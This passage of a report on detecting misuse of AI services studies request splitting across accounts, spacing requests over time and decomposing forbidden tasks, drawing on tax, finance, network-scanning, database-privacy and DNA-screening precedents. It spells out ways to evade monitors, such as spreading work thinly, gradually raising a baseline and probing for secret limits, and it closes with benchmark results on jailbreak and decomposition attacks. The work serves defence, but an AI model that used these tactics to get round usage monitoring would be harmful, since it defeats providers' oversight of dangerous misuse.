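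Bunching could also mean that firms really sold less. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez argue that the firms just below the line would then include unusually productive ones, which spend a smaller share of revenue on both materials and wages, so both shares would rise sharply just above the line. Wages did rise, from about 10% to 11% of revenue, but materials fell from almost 80% to 78%, as expected if firms below the line hid sales, exaggerated their purchases and paid some wages off the books. The test rules out a purely real reduction in output, but it doesn't show how much of the bunching was false reporting.

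### Short sellers and publicity

A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. Under a European Union rule that took effect in November 2012, an investor had to tell the regulator about a short position once it reached 0.2% of a company's shares. At 0.5%, the position became public, along with the investor's name. Jank, Roling and Smajlbegovic (2016), in *Flying Under the Radar*, obtained both the public and the confidential reports for German shares up to March 2015.

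Plotted together, the positions show no obvious excess below 0.5%. Jank and colleagues then separated positions at their highest level from those that had once been larger. An investor in the second group whose position is now between 0.40% and 0.49% has already been named publicly, so has less to hide. Among positions at their highest level, 17.0% were between 0.40% and 0.49%, compared with 8.6% of the others.

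The record-high positions also stayed there longer, for an average of 26 trading days, compared with 21.3 in the interval below and 16.7 in the one above. When such a position changed, it grew in 34% of cases, compared with 42% and 51% in the neighbouring intervals.

These investors weren't necessarily breaking any rule. The regulation counts derivatives as well as borrowed shares, so an investor couldn't get around it by switching between them, and the simplest way to stay private was to bet less. *Flying under the radar* (Jank and colleagues, 2019), a later version of the study, presents evidence suggesting that the investors wanted to stop competitors from copying their strategies. The public limit had a drawback, because bad news about a company reached its share price more slowly when one of these investors was holding back.

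### Czech contracts without open competition

In July 2006 the Czech Republic let public bodies award contracts below certain values without open competition. Officials could invite at least five firms of their choice, and they estimated the contract's value themselves. In *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, Palguta and Pertold (2017) found that contracts bunched just below the new limits, mainly in construction and services and less in goods.

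An earlier draft, Palguta and Pertold's *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement* (2015), describes data on more than 45,000 contracts from 2005 to 2010. Because the data start before the reform, Palguta and Pertold could compare contract values before and after it instead of estimating the usual distribution from a fitted curve. This gave smaller estimates of manipulation. Researchers who fit a curve to one period can mistake an existing cluster, perhaps at a popular budget figure, for a reaction to the limit. The Spanish limit was originally one billion pesetas, a round number that might attract such a cluster, but the bunching there was similar in every year, including those after Spain adopted the euro.

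Contracts just below the limits were roughly three times as likely to go to companies with untraceable owners, which points towards favouritism. An official might undervalue a contract for an innocent reason, to avoid the time and expense of open competition, but hiring such a company doesn't save the official any time. This evidence is indirect and doesn't show that any particular contract was corrupt.

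### Looking for bunching in AI logs

An AI provider could run the same calculation on its own logs. Unlike the Spanish and Czech authorities, it counts the requests itself, so users can't report a false total. Bunching would have to come from users who slow down, stop for the day or continue on another account.

Bunching just below a limit could have harmless causes. A company might process exactly 100 documents every day, or an unrelated rate limit might stop accounts at the same number. The provider should therefore compare its figures with those from before it introduced the limit, and repeat the calculation at numbers where no limit exists. It should also examine groups of accounts separately, since the short sellers' bunching appeared only when Jank and colleagues split the data. It could start with accounts that have just reached their highest use so far.

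If the limit is secret, usage shouldn't bunch just below it. The provider can test this by quietly lowering the limit from 100 to 80. If the excess just below 100 moves to just below 80, users have learned the limit or are reacting to its effects. That would be direct evidence, unavailable to outsiders, for the first premise of the argument against static thresholds.

This test would miss a careful splitter. Someone who sends 10,000 requests a day through 1,000 accounts makes ten requests on each, far below a limit of 100. Those accounts join the many ordinary ones at the low end of the distribution, so they don't stand out from the curve. The Moonshot accounts that averaged about six requests a day would have left no bunching either. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez mention a similar problem in Spain, where some firms reportedly split into several legal entities. Two entities with €4 million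 each are well below the €6 million line.

Bunching just below a limit reveals only people who know the limit and want to get as much as possible out of each account, so a provider that finds no bunching can't conclude that nobody is splitting requests.

### When secrecy deters more

A secret limit sometimes deters less than a public one. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, uses speeding drivers to explain when schools should announce what an exam will cover. In his working paper, *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004), he recommends telling drivers where the police are when there are few police, and keeping the locations secret when police are plentiful or the fine is high compared with the benefit of speeding.

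Suppose a town has 100 roads, the fine for speeding is $200, and speeding on any road is worth $30 to a driver. Drivers know how many patrols there are, and they speed whenever the expected fine is below $30.

| Patrols | What drivers know | Expected fine where a patrol might be | Roads where drivers obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Nothing about locations | $20 | 0 |
| 10 | The exact roads | $200 | 10 |
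| 10 | The patrols are somewhere on 50 named roads | $40 | 50 |
| 20 | Nothing about locations | $40 | 100 |
| 20 | The exact roads | $200 | 20 |

With 10 patrols, complete secrecy spreads the risk so thinly that nobody slows down. With 20, it makes everyone slow down everywhere. In general, secrecy works when

p · F > v

where p is the chance of being caught, F is the penalty and v is the benefit of breaking the rule.

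The best use of 10 patrols is to name 50 roads without revealing which of them are patrolled, because this concentrates the risk enough to deter drivers on all 50. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows a related result, that occasional periods of intense surveillance can be part of the best strategy for police who want to minimise crime.

On an AI service, the penalty for being caught, F, is mostly the value of the account. Suppose a replacement account costs $5 and the misuse is worth $2 per account. A secret limit then deters the user only if the provider catches more than 40% of the accounts. For an established business that would lose $5,000 with its account, a chance of being caught above 0.04% is enough to deter the same misuse. Secret limits therefore deter customers with valuable accounts more than users who can easily replace theirs.

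Announcing a limit has a different weakness. In the speeding example, the announced roads become safer and the others are no worse than before. But a user who knows a volume limit can keep all of the work below it, which leaves the provider with no protection. An announcement makes more sense when the user can't avoid review by keeping volume low. A provider could say that it reviews every account used to ask detailed questions about a particular dangerous virus, however few.

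Lazear's calculation also covers only deterrence. A provider that wants evidence about a group of attackers may prefer to watch them for a while without stopping them, which requires secrecy.

### Drawing the limit at random

A provider could give each account its own secret limit. Suppose it replaces a limit of 100 requests a day for every account with limits drawn at random from 50 to 150, each value equally likely. Someone who splits requests and wants to avoid every flag has to stay at 50 a day on each account, which restricts them as much as halving the limit for everyone would.

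But a fixed limit of 50 would flag every honest customer who makes 75 requests a day, while the random limit flags only a quarter of them. The random limit would probably still wrongly flag more customers than a fixed limit of 100, because light users usually outnumber heavy ones.

If the provider draws a new limit every day, the customer who makes 75 requests a day has a 25% chance of being flagged each day and will almost certainly be flagged within 20 working days. If it never changes the limit, a patient user can eventually learn the limit for each account. Redrawing the limit every few months would be a reasonable compromise.

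The calculation assumes a splitter who needs to keep every account. Someone who can replace accounts cheaply might run each one at 100 requests a day and accept that about half will be flagged. The random limit then raises the splitter's costs only modestly, unless one flagged account lets the provider find the others.

### Auditing accounts below the limit

Tax authorities and police don't have to wait for someone to cross a line, and neither does an AI provider. It can pick accounts at random each day and review what they did. If it reviews a share q of accounts daily, the chance that it reviews at least one of a splitter's a accounts during n days is

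1 − (1 − q)^(a·n)

The exponent is the number of account-days, so the splitter can't reduce the risk by using more accounts for fewer days, or fewer accounts for more days. With q at 0.1%, a job of 100 account-days has a 9.5% chance of at least one review. If a tighter limit doubles the job to 200 account-days, the chance rises to about 18%. The limit and the audits reinforce each other because spreading the work more thinly gives the provider more chances to find it.

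Large campaigns would almost certainly face some reviews. If all 5,380 Moonshot accounts had been active for the whole ten days, a daily 0.1% audit would have made about 54 selections from them. But those accounts were forwarding ordinary customers' questions, and a reviewer who read one in isolation might have seen nothing wrong.

Random audits are a very inefficient way to find isolated misusers. In the earlier example of a million accounts, the usage limit missed 20 of the 100 that were misusing the service. Auditing a random 0.1% of accounts each day would take about 1,000 reviews and find one of those 20 roughly every 50 days, even if reviewers never made a mistake. That is about one misusing account per 50,000 reviews, compared with about one per 64 when reviewing accounts flagged by the limit.

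Reviewing a random sample of accounts mainly helps a provider estimate how much misuse its limit misses. A provider that reviews only flagged accounts doesn't know this, so it can't calculate the limit's recall. At one discovery every 50 days, a reliable estimate would take years, but a few weeks might be enough for more common kinds of misuse.

### Changing the limit

A fixed limit can become outdated even if nobody evades it. The Spanish limit stayed the same from 1995 to 2007, while the number of firms above it grew from 11,107 to 34,923, mainly because of economic growth and inflation. The unit's staff did not grow with them. An AI usage limit could become outdated much faster, since a customer who starts using a programming agent may send many times more requests than before.

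The European Union has changed its short-selling rule openly. Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, announced that the threshold for confidential reports would fall permanently from 0.2% to 0.1%, and that investors with existing positions between the two would have to report them. The threshold for publication was still 0.5% after the change, according to BaFin's *Notification and publication requirements for net short positions* (2022). Regulators could therefore see more of the positions below the publication threshold without moving the threshold itself, which investors try to avoid reaching. An AI provider could similarly keep records for review from a low level of use and act only at a higher one.

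When a provider secretly changes its limits, a user who splits requests to stay under them can no longer rely on the limit they worked out last month, and has to test again or leave a wider margin. Honest customers may also be flagged for a workload that had caused no trouble for a year.

### Problems with secret limits

If every account has the same secret limit and exceeding it triggers a block, a user can discover the limit cheaply. When the block is immediate, the user can send requests from one account until it stops working, losing only that account. When bans arrive a week later, the user can run ten accounts at different rates and see which are banned, which costs $50 at $5 per account. Giving each account its own random limit makes these tests much less useful, because the user learns little about one account's limit from finding another's.

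Secret rules are also hard to contest. A customer who doesn't know the limit can't point out that the provider counted wrongly, or that a whole office shares the account. The provider could tell a flagged customer what it measured, over what period, and the total, without revealing the limit, which an outside auditor could check. If limits are random, the provider should record each draw in advance so that the auditor can confirm that staff didn't choose a limit to fit an account they already wanted to close.

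A threshold can't be secret if people have to report crossing it. European short sellers have until 3:30 p.m. on the next trading day to do so, which they could hardly manage without knowing what the threshold is. The American opioid distributors complained about this kind of uncertainty. Secrecy is easier to justify for a limit that the provider's staff use only to decide what to review. If a business can lose access for crossing a limit, it needs notice, either through a published rule or through a warning with enough time to explain.

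## Detecting requests spaced over time

Spacing out requests can evade a static threshold because a user who stays under the limit in one window starts the next with a count of zero. A monitor can change how the count resets, or keep a running total that grows each day the user's activity is slightly too high.

### Fixed, sliding and leaky counts

A fixed window resets the count to zero at set times, such as midnight. This lets a user send up to twice the limit in a short period around the reset. Johnston (2026), in *Build 5 Rate Limiters with Redis*, gives the example of a limit of 10 requests per 10 seconds. A client that sends 10 requests at second 9 and another 10 at second 11 has sent 20 in two seconds without breaking the limit. American cash reporting has the same gap at the end of each business day.

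A sliding window always covers the most recent period of a fixed length, so clients can't evade it by timing requests around a reset. The exact version stores the time of every request, which can mean 10,000 entries per client for a limit of 10,000 requests an hour. Another version uses less memory by estimating the count from two fixed windows. *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*, by Desgats, explains how the internet company Cloudflare does this. Suppose a client made 42 requests in the previous minute and 18 in the first 15 seconds of this one. Three-quarters of the previous minute still falls within the last 60 seconds, so the estimate is 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5. Of 400 million real requests, the method wrongly allowed or blocked 0.003%.

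A leaky count rises with each request and drains at a steady rate, and the monitor acts when the count passes a set level. Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates to websites, moved to a version of this method after years of using mostly week-long windows. Frank (2025), in *Scaling Our Rate Limits to Prepare for a Billion Active Certificates*, explains that under the old system subscribers could use up a week's allowance in moments and then have to wait days. The new system stores just one time for each limit, which is when the next request would be due at a steady pace. Each request moves that time later, and the system refuses a request when the stored time is too far ahead of the clock. Anthropic also refills its rate limits continuously instead of resetting them at fixed intervals.

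These designs prevent bursts, but they do little to catch requests spread over time. A limit of 100 requests a day allows about 3,000 in 30 days, whether the window is fixed or sliding. A leaky count does better only if it drains much more slowly than 100 requests a day, and the designer has to choose that rate.

### From Wald's test to Page's running total

In the 1940s, statisticians worked on a similar problem, which was how to stop testing as soon as the evidence was good enough. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced a method that doesn't fix the number of observations in advance. After each observation, the tester calculates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of everything seen so far under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. The tester accepts the first hypothesis if the ratio rises above an upper boundary, accepts the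 second if it falls below a lower one, and otherwise takes another observation. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average.

Wald's test stops once it reaches a decision, but a user who is honest today may start misusing a service next month. Continuing the calculation wouldn't work either, because a long honest history would build up so much evidence of innocence that the user could then misuse the service for months before being flagged.

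In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page solved this with the cumulative sum:

S = max(0, S + x − k), flag when S exceeds h

Here x is the day's count, k is an allowance that the monitor subtracts every day, and h is the limit on the running total S. This total falls on days when x is less than k, but never below zero, so a user can't use earlier quiet days to offset later requests.

The allowance k follows from Wald's test. If daily use is normally distributed with the same spread for both kinds of user, the evidence from one day is proportional to the distance between x and the midpoint of the two averages, so the best k is that midpoint. According to the University of the Aegean's *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a chart with this k detects the chosen shift faster than any other chart with the same average time between false alarms.

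### A user who sends 35 requests a day

Suppose a service counts requests of one sensitive kind, such as questions about software vulnerabilities. Legitimate users average 20 a day with a standard deviation of 10, and their daily counts are independent and normally distributed. A user spreading a larger job over several days averages 35 a day, with the same standard deviation.

A fixed limit of 60 a day is four standard deviations above the average for legitimate users. A legitimate user has about a 0.003% chance of exceeding it each day, which gives about 32 false flags a day per million users. The spacing user has a 0.62% chance each day, so the first flag comes after an average of about 161 days (1/0.0062). According to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, the standard deviation of the wait is about as large as its mean for a limit on single observations. The spacing user has a 17% chance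 of being flagged in the first 30 days.

For the cumulative sum, k is 27.5, halfway between 20 and 35, and h is 58. A formula by the statistician David Siegmund gives the approximate average number of days to a flag:

days = (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

In the formula, Δ = (user's average − k) / standard deviation, and b = h / standard deviation + 1.166. For a legitimate user, Δ is −0.75 and b is 6.966, which gives about 30,700 days until a false flag. That is 33 false flags a day per million users, nearly the same as with the fixed limit. For the spacing user, Δ is +0.75, which gives 8.4 days until a flag.

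| User's average per day | Days to a flag, fixed limit of 60 | Days to a flag, cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (legitimate) | 31,600 | 30,700 |
| 23 | 9,300 | 1,290 |
| 25 | 4,300 | 225 |
| 30 | 741 | 20 |
| 35 | 161 | 8.4 |
| 50 | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| 60 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

The 161-day figure also depends on the user who spaces out requests carelessly sending far more than usual on occasional days. A user who sends exactly 35 requests every day never passes the fixed limit, but adds 7.5 to S each day, so S passes 58 on the eighth day.

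The cumulative sum has less of an advantage over a longer window. A limit of 246 on a rolling seven-day total is also four standard deviations above the legitimate average, and the spacing user averages 245 a week, so the chance of a flag at the end of the first full week is about even. But the designer of a seven-day window has to guess how the user will spread the work, while the cumulative sum in effect checks every length of window at once. This is because S exceeds h whenever the last n days total more than 58 + 27.5n for some n, which is 85.5 for one day, 250.5 for a week and 883 for 30 days.

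Its one-day limit is looser than the fixed limit, so a user could send 80 requests in one day and then stop without being flagged. Running both rules would catch that, but it would nearly double the false flags.

A user who knows both rules and controls their volume exactly can still send 27 requests a day indefinitely, compared with 60 under the fixed limit alone. In the earlier model of accounts and days, lowering the safe daily number from 60 to 27.5 raises the lowest cost of a long job by about 48%.

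Extra accounts help the user much more. If five accounts each send the ordinary 20 requests plus three of the extra 15, each averages 23. The cumulative sum then takes about 1,290 days, or three and a half years, to flag a given account. The first of the five would be flagged after roughly 260 days, but an analyst who looked at that account would see little unusual. A user who doesn't need the 20 ordinary requests as cover could send seven requests a day from each account, and no running total for a single account would reveal that.

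### Bursty use

Real use rarely follows the normal distribution assumed in the example, because counts can't be negative and most services have some customers with occasional very busy days. If daily use follows a gamma distribution with the same average and standard deviation but skewed towards high values, the fixed limit produces about 2,300 false flags a day per million users instead of 32. The cumulative sum also produces more false flags, since single days above 85.5 would alone cause 37 a day, more than the normal model predicts in total.

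Busy days also come in runs, since people work on projects and meet deadlines. This hardly affects how often users exceed a fixed daily limit, but it greatly increases false flags from a running total. A correlation of 0.5 between one day and the next triples the variance of long totals. By a rough calculation, the average time to a legitimate user's first false flag then falls from 84 years to a few months, so a provider that took h from the textbook formula would unexpectedly get thousands of false flags a day. Raising h to about 170 would restore the original rate. Detecting the user who spaces out requests would then take about three weeks, which is still much less than 161 days.

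The largest problem may be that honest customers differ from one another. Suppose 1% of the million users are security researchers who average 35 of these requests a day, so that their counts look exactly like the spacing user's. The fixed limit flags about 62 of these 10,000 people a day, while the cumulative sum flags nearly 1,200. A provider should therefore set k and h by running the rule on its own past logs, and will probably need different values for different kinds of customer.

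### What port scanning adds

Network security faced the problem of spaced requests before AI services did. Attackers often begin with a port scan, in which they try many addresses on a network to find vulnerable machines. The simplest defence flags any outside computer that contacts more than a set number of addresses within a set time. An attacker who knows the time window can avoid being flagged by scanning more slowly.

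In *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004) applied Wald's test to detecting port scans. Scanners don't know which addresses are in use, so most of their connections fail, while most connections from ordinary visitors succeed. They assumed that a connection to a new address succeeds with probability 0.8 for a benign computer and 0.2 for a scanner. Each failure therefore multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each success divides it by 4. For a target detection rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%, the test flags a computer once the ratio reaches 0.99/0.01 = 99. Three failures in a row give a ratio of 64 and four give 256, so the test can flag a scanner on its fourth attempt.

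The calculation does not depend on time, so four failed connections count the same whether they occur within a second or over a day. A scanner therefore gains nothing by waiting. The cumulative sum, by contrast, decreases by k every day.

Jung and colleagues tested the method on 24-hour records from two research institutes in Berkeley, California. They compared it with two intrusion detection systems that used fixed counts. Bro flagged a computer after 20 different addresses, mostly counting only failed connections for common services, and Snort after five addresses within 60 seconds. These are the results from the larger site, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, leaving out known worms and some other traffic that Bro didn't check for scanning:

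| | Sequential test | Bro | Snort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known scanners flagged, of 121 | 121 | 121 | 63 |
| Suspected scanners flagged, of 692 | 659 | 0 | 28 |
| Benign computers flagged, of 2,811 | 30 | 0 | 57 |
| Average addresses contacted before a flag | 4.1 | 21.4 | 14.1 |

The smaller site had similar results, with 234 of 236 suspected scanners flagged and no false positives among 96 benign computers.

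The labels used to judge the two methods were not fully independent of them. The known scanners were the ones Bro had already flagged, so Bro was almost certain to catch them. Jung and colleagues classed a computer as a suspected scanner if at least 80% of the addresses it tried had failed to connect, which is close to what their test measures, and they concede that the argument is "nearly circular". The speed comparison is more reliable. On scanners that both methods caught, the sequential test needed about four addresses and Bro about 21. The records covered only a day, so the study didn't test scans spread over weeks.

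Of the 30 false positives, 29 were web crawlers and proxies. A proxy combines many people's traffic under one address, much as a reseller combines many customers' requests under one account on an AI service. A scanner can also hide by mixing in connections to servers it knows are running, since each successful connection offsets a failed one.

Detecting more scanners also meant having more to block. In one day at the laboratory, the test flagged nearly 14,000 computers, counting worms. The laboratory's blocking system couldn't handle thousands of blocks a day, so somebody would have had to decide which scanners were worth blocking.

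Later researchers again took the rate of activity into account. Schechter, Jung and Berger (2004), in *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections*, combined a sequential test with a limit on new connections. Jung, Milito and Paxson (2008), in *On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms*, developed a sequential test of how quickly a computer contacts new destinations. Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011), in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, point out that machines and services now come and go on many networks, which would make a failed connection weaker evidence of scanning.

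On an AI service, the nearest equivalent of a failed connection is a refused request. Suppose the service refuses 2% of a legitimate user's requests and 20% of a misuser's (invented figures). Each refusal multiplies the likelihood ratio by 10, and each answered request multiplies it by 0.8/0.98, or about 0.82. Three refusals in ten requests give a ratio of about 240, well over the boundary of 99, even if the requests are a month apart. But 12 harmless requests cancel one refusal, and the method is better at detecting users who keep probing for what the model will answer than users who already know how to split their task into requests it will answer.

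### Limits based on a user's own history

A provider can avoid flagging every security researcher by comparing each user's activity with a personal baseline instead of the shared average of 20. The baseline could be a moving average that shifts each day by a fraction λ of the gap between that day's use and the old baseline. A researcher who always sends 35 requests a day would then no longer stand out, but an account whose use suddenly rises would. This could have helped detect the misuse of the stolen API key described earlier, if the hackers' requests noticeably raised the company's use.

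New accounts have no usage history to compare against. If the provider takes the first few weeks as normal, a user who starts at 35 a day gets a baseline of 35, and that rate will never look unusual. Starting every account's baseline at the group average of 20 is better, but with λ at 5%, the baseline rises too quickly for the rule to flag a steady 35 a day. S peaks at about 49 after two weeks, short of the 58 needed for a flag, and then falls. The same happens when an established user jumps from 20 to 35. With λ at 1%, the baseline rises slowly enough for the rule to flag both users on the ninth day.

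A patient user can also raise the baseline gradually, as pharmacies could by ordering slightly more opioids each month. If daily use grows by g requests each day, the baseline trails it by g/λ. With λ at 5%, a user who adds one daily request every ten days stays only two above the baseline, within the allowance of 7.5. At that gap, Siegmund's formula gives an average wait of more than nine years for a flag, while the user gets from 20 to 35 requests a day in 150 days. With λ at 1%, the user can add only one daily request every 50 days to keep the same gap, so the rise takes 750 days.

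A slower baseline therefore makes drift much harder, but it also takes longer to adjust to a business's legitimate growth. A sensible provider would also set a shared upper limit, so that no account can raise its allowance indefinitely by gradually increasing its usage. It could also stop updating the baseline while S is high, and ask the customer about the increase before accepting it as normal.

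### What the monitor has to keep

The cumulative sum and the moving average each require storing only one number per user, and neither requires the text of old requests once the service has classified them. For a legitimate user in the worked example, S is zero on about two days in three, so the provider could delete it on those days without losing information.

Storage still grows with the number of things the provider tracks. When Let's Encrypt began recording repeated failures for each account-domain pair, stored timestamps rose from 12.6 million to over 30 million within a week, though Frank reports no noticeable slowdown.

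Most of the loss of privacy comes from investigating a flag. An analyst who sees that S has passed 58 knows only that somebody asked many questions of a certain kind, and has to read the questions to find out why. If the provider deletes text after 30 days, as Amazon does for some Claude models, the analyst can check a rise that took eight days but not one that took two years. Keeping everyone's text for two years would expose a large amount of confidential work to staff, hackers and courts in order to catch very few people. Even without the text, the numbers can be sensitive, since someone could infer a good deal about a person from a long record of how often they ask about a disease or a weapon.

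A compromise is to store the numbers for every user but store text only once S passes half its limit. In the worked example, a user who sends 35 requests a day reaches that point after about four days, so the analyst can read roughly the second half of the requests. At any time, the provider would also be storing text from about 0.5% of legitimate users (5,000 per million) instead of all of them, though burstier use would raise that number.

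## Harmful results assembled from permitted answers

A running total does not help detect a decomposed task, in which the answers to a few different requests are harmful only when combined. Designers of statistical databases were studying a version of this problem in the 1970s.

### Two averages that reveal a salary

A statistical database answers questions about groups, such as the average income in a district, but is supposed to keep each person's record confidential. An obvious safeguard is to refuse questions about very small groups. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that this safeguard almost always fails.

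Their example is an invented university college with 12 employees. The database refuses to answer questions about fewer than two people. It also refuses questions about more than ten, because a user could otherwise ask about everyone, then about everyone except one person, and subtract. Suppose a user knows that Dodd is the only woman who is a professor of computer science, and wants to know her salary. The database won't answer a question about her alone, but it will provide two averages:

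- The five women at the college earn an average of $18,000.
- The four women who are not computer science professors earn an average of $18,750.

The first group earns 5 × $18,000 = $90,000 in total and the second earns 4 × $18,750 = $75,000, so Dodd earns the difference, $15,000. Either average on its own could appear in an annual report without harm.

Raising the minimum group size doesn't solve the problem. Let n be the number of people in the database and k the minimum size. Denning and colleagues proved that any group T with between 2k and n − 2k members lets a user work out the total for any forbidden small group C:

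total(C) = total(C or T) + total(C or not T) − total(everyone)

The first two totals on the right count everyone once and C a second time, so subtracting the total for everyone leaves C. The user gets the total for everyone by adding the totals for T and for everyone outside T. In the college, T can be the seven men. The men and Dodd together earn $119,000, the women earn $90,000 and everyone earns $194,000, which again gives $15,000 for Dodd. The method can work until k reaches a quarter of the database, and by then the database rejects many of the questions honest researchers want to ask.

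A minimum group size has the same weakness as a stateless monitor, because it is applied to each question separately. *Secure Databases* (1979) criticised the access controls of the time for having "no notion of a history of information already given out". But a history is useful only if the operator also has a rule for which combinations of answers are dangerous.

### A budget for privacy

Some early remedies made the answers less exact. Dorothy Denning proposed calculating each answer from a random sample of the matching records, so that the user couldn't control exactly who was in a group. Another approach adds random noise to the answers. If the noise is new each time, a user can repeat a question 100 times and average the results, which cuts the typical error to a tenth. The operator therefore has to limit the total information released as well as making each answer less exact.

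Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, does both. Take two databases, D and D′, that are identical except that one person's record is missing from D′. A method A of producing randomised answers is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

P(A(D) in S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) in S)

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. When ε is small, any answer would have been almost as likely without that person's record, so it reveals little about them.

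Two answers with privacy losses ε₁ and ε₂ have a combined loss of at most ε₁ + ε₂, whatever the questions were and even if the user chose the second question after seeing the first answer. The operator can therefore set a limit on the total loss from users' questions and stop answering once the total reaches it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that Dodd's record is in the database. One answer with an ε of 0.5 can raise that to at most 62%, two such answers to at most 73%, and ten to at most 99.3%.

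Differential privacy hides individuals while leaving facts about large groups almost intact, because the noise needed for a total depends on how much one person can change it. If nobody earns more than $30,000, an ε of 0.5 requires an average error of $60,000. That error makes the total for five women useless, but it is less than 0.1% of a $90 million payroll for 5,000 people.

A privacy budget is itself a static threshold. It limits the total ε across all questions, and that total never resets. The budget has to cover all users together, because two users can pool their answers. It works because ε puts a reliable upper bound on the privacy loss from any combination of questions, which a count of questions does not.

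### Why language models have no comparable unit

An AI provider would need a similar measure of how much each answer contributes to harm. Suppose a harmful task requires four answers and is impossible with only three. If the provider scores each answer by the harm it adds to the earlier ones, the first three score zero and whichever answer comes last gets the full score. If each answer scores a quarter of the harm instead, a student who asks four questions from four different tasks reaches the limit without being able to do anything dangerous. A user who already has two of the answers from a library can complete the task using only half the limit.

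Differential privacy avoids this problem because it measures what an answer reveals about one record, and its guarantee holds no matter what the user already knows. But the harm from a language model's answers depends on the user's knowledge, equipment and intentions, most of which the provider can't see.

Adding noise to the answers wouldn't help much either. An honest researcher can usually still use an average that is slightly off, but a small error in computer code may stop it from working for everyone. A budget shared by all customers would be worse still, since the provider would have to stop answering everyone's chemistry questions once some number of people had asked them.

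Researchers have tried to measure how much forbidden information a model's answers leak. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) point out that one such attempt, by Glukhov and colleagues, used questions that strong models answer directly anyway. Any measure like this also requires someone to decide in advance which answers are forbidden, which is feasible for a test but much harder for everything a customer might ask.

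### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order face a problem that falls between these two. The pieces of a divided order differ from each other, but the company can compare them with a known whole, because governments and companies keep lists of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins.

American policy on checking orders against such lists began as advice. The Department of Health and Human Services published a draft, *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers*, in 2009, and the government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. In April 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) released a screening framework. Anyone receiving federal funds for life sciences research had to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that followed it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.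 The framework set the minimum length for screening at 200 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, and this minimum was due to fall to 50 in October 2026.

A minimum length is a static threshold applied to each piece. Lowering it catches shorter pieces but also produces more false matches, because harmless organisms share many short stretches of DNA with harmful ones.

The framework's status then became unclear. An executive order of 5 May 2025 gave officials 90 days to revise or replace it, and they missed the deadline. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) says the order cancelled the existing requirements. But Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, still expected a stricter standard to begin on 13 October 2026, requiring suppliers to look for sequences with dangerous functions, even if they don't resemble anything on a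 government list. By 2 October, the government had not issued its promised guidance on how to do this.

The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says its main requirements are that suppliers screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that a federal standards agency has verified, check who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Like the 2024 framework, it applies only to buyers with federal funding. Two bills in Congress could extend screening to the rest of the market. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* says the Senate version would require suppliers to screen both orders and customers.

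Wang (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (China Science Daily) that the biologist Kevin Esvelt welcomed the new US rules on synthetic DNA but warned that someone could still split an order into short pieces and spread them among suppliers. Reporting flagged orders does little about this if no supplier receives anything worth flagging. The DEA's database of suspicious opioid orders has the same gap. Eight years of records would help an investigator reconstruct a split order, but only after something had prompted the investigation. If several suppliers used the same screening software, its operator might be able to compare their orders, though customers would want strict limits on who could see their unpublished research.

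Suppliers also vary in how carefully they screen. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of them to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want policies to keep malicious buyers uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that screening may spread to suppliers outside the United States without a treaty, because they want to sell to American customers.

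A DNA supplier that received every piece of a divided order could check the assembled result against its list of dangerous sequences. An AI provider has no comparable list, so even if it saw all four requests in a decomposed task, it would have to judge what the answers might be for. Researchers have mostly tested other language models for making that judgment.

### How much splitting helps, and how visible it is

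Brown and colleagues published their benchmark in June 2025 and revised it in April 2026. It measures how much a protected model helps an attacker and how easily a monitor can spot the requests. Its main test has 50 multiple-choice biology questions, with another 15 on cybersecurity. A language model generated thousands of candidate questions, and about 1% passed three filters. Strong models willing to answer had to give the same answer, a safety-trained model had to refuse the question, and weak models had to get it wrong in at least four of five attempts.

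The measure of help is called misuse uplift:

uplift = success rate of the attack − success rate of the weak model alone

In the main experiment, the attacker was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It divided each question into harmless-looking parts, sent them to a protected model and used the replies to choose an answer. Each attack could make up to 12 calls to the protected model. The table shows the share of biology questions answered correctly, counting refusals as wrong. Random guessing would score about 25%.

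| Protected model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Best decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1% | 19% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 47% | 46% |
| o3 | 31% | 57% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 71% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 89% | 82% |

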